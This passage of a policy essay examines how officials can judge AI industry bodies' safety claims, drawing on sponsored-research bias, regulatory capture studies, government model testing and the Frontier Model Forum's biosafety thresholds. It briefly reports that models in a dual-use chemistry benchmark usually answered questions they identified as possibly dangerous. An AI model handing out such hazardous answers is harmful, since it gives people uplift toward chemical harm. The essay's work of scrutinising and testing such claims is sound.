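Lundh and colleagues found no difference between sponsored and other trials in how they assigned patients to treatments or in selective reporting of outcomes. Sponsored trials more often had satisfactory blinding, which means that the people involved did not know who received which treatment. Differences in these standard measures of quality therefore could not explain the favourable results. Sponsors may choose questions that are likely to favour their product, such as how it compares with a weak alternative. An innocent explanation is that companies pay for large trials mainly when earlier research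 suggests that a product works.

*Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* also found that results usually favoured the sponsor, in 92% of 303 trials funded by industry alone and 80% of 106 trials with mixed funding. The sample contains only highly cited trials, and doctors may cite successful treatments more often, so these percentages probably overstate the success rate of sponsored trials in general.

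Food research is closer to the tobacco end of the range. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025), a paper on language technology research, cites a 2007 analysis by Lesser and colleagues, which found that nutrition studies funded entirely by industry were about seven times as likely to reach favourable conclusions as studies with no industry money. Reviews and nutrition studies probably leave more freedom to choose and interpret evidence than drug trials do. If so, an AI body's broad judgement that a practice is adequate deserves more scepticism than its report of a score on a fixed test.

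#### How honest researchers can produce a biased record

A sponsor can skew a body of research without corrupting anyone. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) describes "industrial selection", in which companies fund scientists whose views and methods already suit them and then leave them alone. Suppose 100 scientists each publish one paper a year, and 20 of them use methods that tend to find little harm. About one paper in five then reports little harm. If a company gives those 20 enough money to publish four papers a year each, they produce 80 of the 160 papers, and about half of the literature reports little harm, though every paper may be honest.

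In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) examined 295 papers in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. They searched public records for funding, joint work or employment that connected the papers' authors with Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, three of which belong to the Frontier Model Forum. They found recent ties for 49% of the papers, but readers could have identified a link from the paper itself in only 20%. Among the 227 papers whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had such ties.

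Papers with industry ties were also over-represented in research on how people share misinformation and rare in research on how platforms work. They received about twice as much attention as other papers, counting citations, news coverage and policy documents. Bak-Coleman and colleagues did not test whether the tied papers were wrong. They also counted any recent collaboration with a company's employees as a tie, so some ties may have had no effect on the research.

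*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) criticises an article that called for more evidence before governments adopt far-reaching AI regulation. The article did not disclose that five of its 17 authors, including a vice president of AI research at Meta, had industry affiliations. Asking for evidence is usually good advice, but it also delays regulation, and readers would have wanted to know who gained from the delay.

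### Do AI companies' warnings go against their interest?

A common rule of thumb is to believe people when they say things against their own interest. The Bayes example supports this rule, since the interested body's "unsafe" was nearly as convincing as the neutral body's. Leading AI developers regularly warn that their products could be dangerous, which makes them look very credible.

The rule works only if a false warning would harm the developer. Suppose a developer warns about 80% of real dangers and, because warnings scare off customers, raises a false alarm in only 5% of harmless cases. A warning should then raise an official's belief in the danger from 50% to 94%. If warnings also benefit the developer, and it raises a false alarm in 40% of harmless cases, the same warning should raise that belief only to 67%.

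A large developer could gain from a safety warning that leads to compulsory testing, because the tests would raise its rivals' costs. If a test costs $10 million, a company with $10 billion in revenue spends 0.1% of it, while a company with $20 million spends half. California's SB 53 and Hassabis's plan for a testing body only partly fit this theory, because both largely spare small developers. But they could still burden large rivals, including developers of open models.

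A warning can also work as advertising, because dangerous models are usually powerful and investors put money into powerful models. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. It restricted access to the model and started a project to help defenders fix the flaws. Ding (2026) notes in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later called the presentation "fear-based marketing". Altman runs Anthropic's closest competitor, so his remark also suited his own interests.

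Ding's paper models such a warning. A laboratory finds verifiable evidence of a danger and decides whether to publish it. Publication helps defenders, but it also gives a rival a sign that the laboratory has made progress, and the rival may speed up its own research. An advanced laboratory has more to lose if that happens, so it withholds the evidence more often.

For example, suppose 60% of the laboratories with evidence of a danger are advanced, and a rival speeds up only if it thinks a laboratory that warns is at least 50% likely to be advanced. Publishing brings the laboratory a reward of 3.5 units, minus a loss that is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10. If the rival speeds up, an advanced laboratory loses 3 units and a less advanced one loses 1. Ding's formulas then give the first row below. The second row shows what happens if the reward for publishing rises to 5.6, perhaps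 because warnings have become good publicity.

| Value of publishing | Advanced laboratories that warn | Less advanced laboratories that warn | Warnings after which the rival speeds up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| 5.6 | 32% | 48% | 80% |

In the model, a laboratory cannot publish evidence it does not have, so every warning is true whatever the laboratory's motive. But most laboratories with evidence of a danger do not publish it, so the lack of a warning is poor evidence of safety. Advanced laboratories issue 50% of the warnings in both rows, so an official who studied only the published warnings would not notice that the race had intensified.

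Ding also finds that a laboratory's motive for publishing a warning affects whether the warning improves safety. If its only reward is a lower risk of an accident that would hurt it too, its willingness to publish shows that the benefit to defenders outweighs the added risk from the race. If it also gains outside rewards, such as a subsidy or good publicity, its willingness to publish no longer shows this. A warning that is also an advertisement can therefore be accurate and still leave everyone less safe. This result is theoretical, and Ding says that public records cannot establish whether Anthropic's disclosure changed OpenAI's release schedule.

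Individual warnings differ a good deal in what they cost the companies behind them.

| Warning | Who could check it | Cost to those who made it | Possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April 2026: its model found serious software flaws | The people who maintain the software | A restricted release | Publicity for the model's abilities |
| Frontier Model Forum, March 2026: prompt injection remains unsolved | Independent security researchers | AI agents become harder to sell | Small |
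| Frontier Model Forum, December 2024: models may contain information about where laboratories store pathogens | Researchers with access to the models | Possible embarrassment for members | Public money for research that members need |
| Forum's director, June 2026: rivals copy models by training on their answers | Mainly the companies whose models rivals copy | Almost none | Protection from cheaper competitors |

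By the rule of thumb, the Forum's warning about prompt injection deserves the most trust and its warning about copying deserves the least. The copying warning may still be true, but the Forum would have issued it even if it were false.

Every member of a joint industry body has a reason to object to a warning that would hurt them all, so if the body publishes one anyway, that is good evidence that the problem is real or already too well known to deny. Members have no such reason to object to a warning that hurts only outsiders. Officials should therefore ask who a joint warning would hurt, and treat one about open models from a body of closed developers much as they would treat a reassurance about open models from the AI Alliance.

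### A motive does not make a claim false

Defenders of industry research fairly point out that a company that gains from a claim may still be right, and that officials who reject a claim because of who made it make a basic logical error. Even if Altman's description of Anthropic's announcement were entirely accurate, the software flaws would still need fixing.

The reply is correct about evidence that officials can examine themselves. If a company publishes a software flaw and the software's maintainers reproduce it, the company's motive doesn't affect whether the flaw exists. Motive matters when officials have to take a body's word for something. The discount in the Bayes example applies to the verdict "safe", and it shrinks as the body shares the data and methods behind that verdict.

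An interested body's safety claim is still worth something after it is discounted. An official who ignored everything the body said would miss the increase from 50% to 58% in the likelihood that a practice is safe, and would lose much more by ignoring its admissions that a practice is unsafe. Neutral bodies make mistakes too, and the one in the example called a fifth of unsafe practices safe. The choice of body matters little when an official already thinks a practice is 90% likely to be safe, since a "safe" verdict raises that to 98% from the neutral body and 92% from the interested one. It matters far more when the official thinks the practice is probably unsafe. Starting from 10%, the neutral body's verdict raises the likelihood to 33% and the interested body's raises it only to 13%.

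Checking each claim in a report cannot reveal which questions the body decided not to ask, as the tobacco research council's grants showed. An AI body could likewise publish accurate reports on bioweapons and hacking for years while officials heard much less about harms that would cost its members more to prevent.

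## How officials can test such claims

An official who doubts an industry body's safety claim can discount it or try to check it. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed experts about how AI companies influence American policy, then looked for ways to limit that influence. They held 17 interviews in early 2024 with people in government, universities and civil society, mostly in the United States. They did not approach anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose models, so the results show how outsiders see the companies.

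| Channel of influence | Interviews that raised it | Suggested remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting: steering attention to some problems, or setting the default standards and measures | 15 | Let outsiders in earlier; require companies to report |
| Advocacy aimed at officials | 13 | Transparency rules; stronger civil society groups |
| Influence through academics | 10 | Independent funding; access to computing power and data |
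| Information management: withholding or selecting facts | 9 | Reporting rules that let agencies verify what companies tell them |
| Officials' deference to high-status people | 7 | Few; many interviewees thought targeted measures largely unworkable |
| Influence through the media | 7 | Transparency rules; stronger civil society groups |

The counts measure how many of the interviewed experts mentioned a channel, not how much it changes policy. Most of the experts did not think industry had already captured US AI policy. They mainly feared that capture would produce weak rules or none, and only three discussed companies using regulation to affect competition. Wei and colleagues call their remedies preliminary, and most of the experts doubted that transparency rules would be enough.

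In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), Birhane, Angius and colleagues listed 27 mechanisms of regulatory capture, one of which is a consortium that develops practices without other interested groups. They found 249 examples of these mechanisms in 100 news articles. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the 25 articles that researchers had shared with one another but in only 3% of the 75 they sampled from Reuters, so the totals depend heavily on who picked the articles. Two people labelled each article separately, and before any discussion, their labels did not match at all for 35 of the 100 articles.

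Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, tested whether companies overwhelm agencies with technical material. They extracted the citations from 2,664 comments on 40 federal requests about AI. In comments of equal length, universities cited 2.4 times as many sources as businesses, civil society groups 2.3 times as many and trade associations 1.7 times as many. This agrees with Wei and colleagues' study, in which information overload came up in only one interview. However, counting citations can't detect what a company knows and leaves out, and a comment with few sources gives officials less to check.

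People also disagree about whether hurried regulation is the greater risk. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that lawmakers who rush to regulate AI, and who must rely on the dominant companies for expertise, also invite capture. Better ways to check what companies tell officials would help whichever side is right.

### Naming funders and dissenters

An official who knows who paid for a submission can judge how much to discount it. The US Supreme Court requires outsiders who file a brief in a case to name anyone who helped pay for it, except the filer's own members. Because of that exemption, the rule would reveal almost nothing about who paid for an industry body's submission, so an agency that copied the rule would have to drop the exemption.

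Research bodies disclose dissent among their members less often. An agency could ask a body to mark each recommendation that a member opposed, with or without the member's name. Officials could then check a claim of "industry consensus" against the recorded objections. This would cost almost no money, but it would probably make the advice blander, since staff may cut any passage that a member threatens to oppose.

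Disclosure can also backfire. In a 2005 experiment, Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore had people estimate the value of jars of coins with help from advisers who had seen the jars more closely. Some advisers were paid more when the estimates were too high. Those who had to disclose this exaggerated more than those who did not, and the people they advised did not discount the advice enough to make up for it. An official who sees "funded by six AI companies" at the top of a letter but reads the rest as before may end up worse off than with no notice.

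### Seeing the data and the methods

A body that wants officials to rely on a test result can show them the test procedure, every run including the failures, and the raw scores, so that someone else can redo the calculation. Tran and colleagues note that a 2025 executive order tells federal agencies to rely on reproducible and transparent science, so an agency already has grounds to ask for these materials. Companies have little reason to volunteer anything without a request. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* notes that their large internal research teams have no obligation to share what they find.

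Publishing everything would be a mistake in biology. The Frontier Model Forum warns in *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* that reports on AI's dangerous abilities can draw attention to ways of misusing it. The usual solution is to let a few outsiders work with the data in confidence, as Harvard did with its air pollution records. This takes secure facilities and months of legal negotiation.

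Strict open-data rules can also exclude good evidence. In January 2021 the EPA adopted a rule that gave less weight to studies whose underlying data outsiders could not check. Critics said it would sideline research that relied on confidential health records. A federal court threw the rule out within weeks. Requiring confidential access to the data for a qualified checker is better than requiring its publication.

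### Testing by governments

Governments can also run their own tests. The United States does this through the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It tests models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, under agreements announced in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The UK AI Security Institute does similar work. In late 2024 the two bodies jointly tested one model from Anthropic and one from OpenAI before release and published their findings. The British institute also gives away its testing software so others can repeat its methods.

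All of this depends on developers agreeing to take part, and some of it depends on companies building the tests. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or bad purposes. Officials chose the subject, and the company Scale AI built the test and tried it on about 30 models. The models got roughly half the answers right, and the best got about two-thirds. They usually answered even when they identified a question as possibly dangerous. Scale keeps the questions private so that developers can't train models on them, but this also stops outsiders from checking the questions.

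Scale sells testing services, so it gains when governments want more tests. Meta, whose models such a test would cover, bought 49% of Scale in 2025. Neither fact shows that the questions are bad. An agency could deal with both by having its own chemists write some of the questions.

Kelley (2026) reports in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* that NIST will grade models on data that it alone supplies, which is another way to keep its tests fresh.

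The government has disclosed much less about its tests for hacking. The White House settled the details of voluntary tests in August 2026, but Rozen (2026), in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, reported that an official did not immediately reveal what they measured or how the government would report results. The framework was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) also objects that the head of the National Security Agency both sets the secret standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside is in a position to catch an error. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as those run by MITRE and MIT, assess the standards. These centres do not depend on developers'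 fees because their contracts restrict outside work. The extra step would take time and money, and federal agencies would still make the final decision.

### Paying someone to repeat the work

An agency can commission a replication, which means paying an independent team to do a study again. The reanalysis of the air pollution studies was only a partial replication because the team reused the original data. A full replication collects new data, which can be difficult. The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology, which reported in 2021, set out to repeat 193 experiments from 53 well-known papers. It completed 50, partly because none of the papers described its experiments fully enough for another laboratory to copy them. An agency planning replications should therefore ask for complete methods first.

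AI safety claims about biology often rest on uplift studies, which compare people who have a model's help with people who don't. Suppose 5% of unaided novices can complete a laboratory task. A study needs about 140 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 15% at the usual 5% significance level, and about 435 in each group to detect a rise to 10%. Smaller effects cost more to detect because they require recruiting, supervising and paying more people, so an agency has to decide the smallest effect it cares about before it hires anyone.

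### Balanced committees and paid participation

The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 requires committees that advise US agencies to be "fairly balanced" in the views they represent. They must also generally meet in public and keep open records. The FDA uses such committees to discuss new drugs. The law gives little guidance on what balance means, and both companies and their critics can use it. Cigarette makers sued over the membership of the FDA's tobacco committee, and in 2014 a judge ordered the agency to change it. An appeals court threw out that ruling in 2016, almost five years after the dispute began.

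In 1989 the Supreme Court decided that the Act did not cover an American Bar Association committee that the Justice Department regularly consulted about possible judges. An agency can probably consult the Frontier Model Forum in the same way, without any duty to balance its advice. If an agency keeps going back to one private body, it would do better to set up its own committee and give that body one seat.

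A formally balanced consultation is of little use if only companies can afford to attend. From 1975 Congress let the Federal Trade Commission pay people who could not otherwise take part in its rulemaking. Critics complained that the money went mostly to groups that agreed with the commission's staff, and Congress repealed the power in 1994. California's utility regulator has a longer-lasting scheme, which makes utilities pay the costs of groups that have made a "substantial contribution" to a decision. The groups must find the money first and may never get it back, which rules out the poorest. The regulator also judges what counts as a contribution, so a group that tells it something unwelcome risks not being repaid.

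Timing may matter as much as money. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees argued that industry has the most influence very early, before anyone has drafted a proposal. A grant made when the public comment period opens may come too late to change how officials frame the problem.

### The Forum's biosafety thresholds as a test case

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) is a good document to practise on because it is short, public and about a danger that officials take seriously. A threshold is the point at which a model's abilities call for more testing or stronger safeguards. The Forum argues that its members have converged on one, which a model crosses if it can significantly help people with limited scientific expertise obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat, compared with other available resources.

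| Claim | Who can judge it | How |
|---|---|---|
| Members' frameworks contain slight variations on the same threshold | Officials | Read the six published frameworks side by side |
| Thresholds based on ability track danger better than thresholds based on computing power | Officials, with outside scientists | Compare models' test results with the computing power that trained them |
| Information alone may not be enough, because an attacker also needs a laboratory and materials | Officials, with government weapons specialists | Compare with past attempts and current controls |
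| The wider biosafety community shares the emerging consensus | Only members and the other participants | The Forum does not name the participants or record objections |
| Five abilities, such as helping with the release of a weapon, are strong signs that a model has crossed the threshold | Mainly members | Needs results from models without their safeguards |
| Help must be "significant" to count | Nobody, as a matter of fact | Value judgement: how much added danger is acceptable |
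| Crossing the threshold should mainly prompt more assessment or safeguards | Nobody, as a matter of fact | Value judgement: whether it should stop a release instead |

An official could check the first row in a day, because the Forum reprints its members' thresholds in an appendix. The thresholds differ more than "slight variations" suggests. OpenAI measures a model's help against the tools of 2021, Anthropic against the online resources of 2023, and Amazon against what is publicly available now. Google DeepMind's text refers to a "low-resourced" attacker, who might be an expert with few resources rather than a novice. OpenAI treats help to novices as "high" risk, one level below its maximum, while Microsoft puts help to low-skilled attackers at its top level. All the companies worry about amateurs making weapons, but the same model could meet one company's threshold and not another's.

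The choice of baseline can greatly change the result. Suppose a novice has a 2% chance of completing a dangerous step with the tools of 2021, 5% with those of 2023 and 18% with everything available today, including rival models. A new model raises the chance to 20%. That is ten times the 2021 figure, four times the 2023 figure and only slightly above today's. The Forum explains this problem in the brief but leaves it open, since a fixed year may become too rigid as the world changes. It also acknowledges that developers must use their own judgement about what "significant" means.

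The Forum calls for further research and cooperation across the industry, with help from specialists, to settle these questions. That is a sensible way to find out how well a test predicts real ability. But how much extra danger the public should accept is not a technical question, and running an AI company does not qualify anyone to answer it for other people. If the members agree on a meaning for "significant", a developer in California could cite it as an industry-consensus best practice under SB 53, so officials who want a say should propose their own definition first.

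Officials could begin with the claim about laboratories and materials, because they are well placed to judge it. The Frontier Model Forum itself said in its March 2025 letter to the White House that the government has expertise and intelligence on these weapons that exist nowhere else. The claim is also reassuring, because it implies that a model that gives good advice may still not be very dangerous.

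Officials will need to update any answer they reach. In *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), published 14 months after the 2025 brief, the Frontier Model Forum warned that AI agents combined with specialised biological software may have abilities that are not apparent when developers test either one alone. The 2025 brief did tell developers to look at how different abilities interact. But an official who accepted a company's threshold decision in 2025 would now have to ask whether the company had tested its agents together with such software.

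### Thin staffing, silent firms and political officials

Agencies may not have the staff for any of these checks. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), CAISSI has $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and has had no permanent leader for months. This is a strong reason not to test everything, but several of the checks need only one careful reader. The expensive ones are worth reserving for claims that a decision depends on. A replication with a 10% chance of exposing an error that would cost the public $50 million is worth up to $5 million, but most claims in most letters would not justify spending that much.

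Companies might also respond to heavy demands by sharing less, since most of what they now give the US government, including reports of weaknesses in their own models, is voluntary. An agency can limit this risk by asking for more proof when a body wants more from it. A confidential warning about a vulnerability should need no paperwork beyond what helps to fix it. A body that wants its threshold in a national standard should have to show its evidence, and if it refuses, the agency can still read the submission and treat it as an unsupported opinion. Some firms will still stay silent, and officials would then have to decide whether to make reporting compulsory.

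The motives of officials also matter. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked CAISSI's staff to report informally to a White House office, according to ABC News. The centre has stopped publishing its research, and members of Congress began asking why in August. Critics fear that the White House could soften findings to please the industry, while others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. Officials can also turn against a body for political reasons, and federal officials went from favouring the Coalition for Health AI to attacking it within about a year.

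Groups outside the AI industry may also put pressure on regulators. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists teachers, doctors, lawyers and media companies among those who could press a central regulator to hold AI back because it may threaten their livelihoods. The warning is fair, though it applies to every agency that regulates something people earn a living from, and it is a better argument for limiting officials' discretion than for letting companies check themselves. An agency can publish its questions before it sees the answers, ask the same questions of submissions it likes and dislikes, and commit to releasing results by a fixed date. A test of the same model by a second government would also help, since the British and American governments, for example, are unlikely to want the same result every time.

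### A checklist for the next submission

1. Who pays the body, and which of them would gain if the agency accepted the claim?
2. Did any member object to a recommendation? Ask for the objection even if the member stays anonymous.
3. Which sentences state facts that outsiders can check, which rest on members' private evidence, and which are judgements about acceptable risk? Mark each one.
4. Do the sources support the checkable facts? Read the originals, starting with any claim of consensus.
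5. For private evidence, how many tests did the members run, and will they show all of them to an independent checker in confidence? If not, treat the claim as an opinion.
6. Compared with what, and as of what date, is the practice "safe" or the added risk "small"?
7. What result would have led the body to the opposite conclusion?
8. Who would bear the harm if the claim is wrong, and has anyone heard from them?
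9. Would the agency ask all this of a submission it agreed with?
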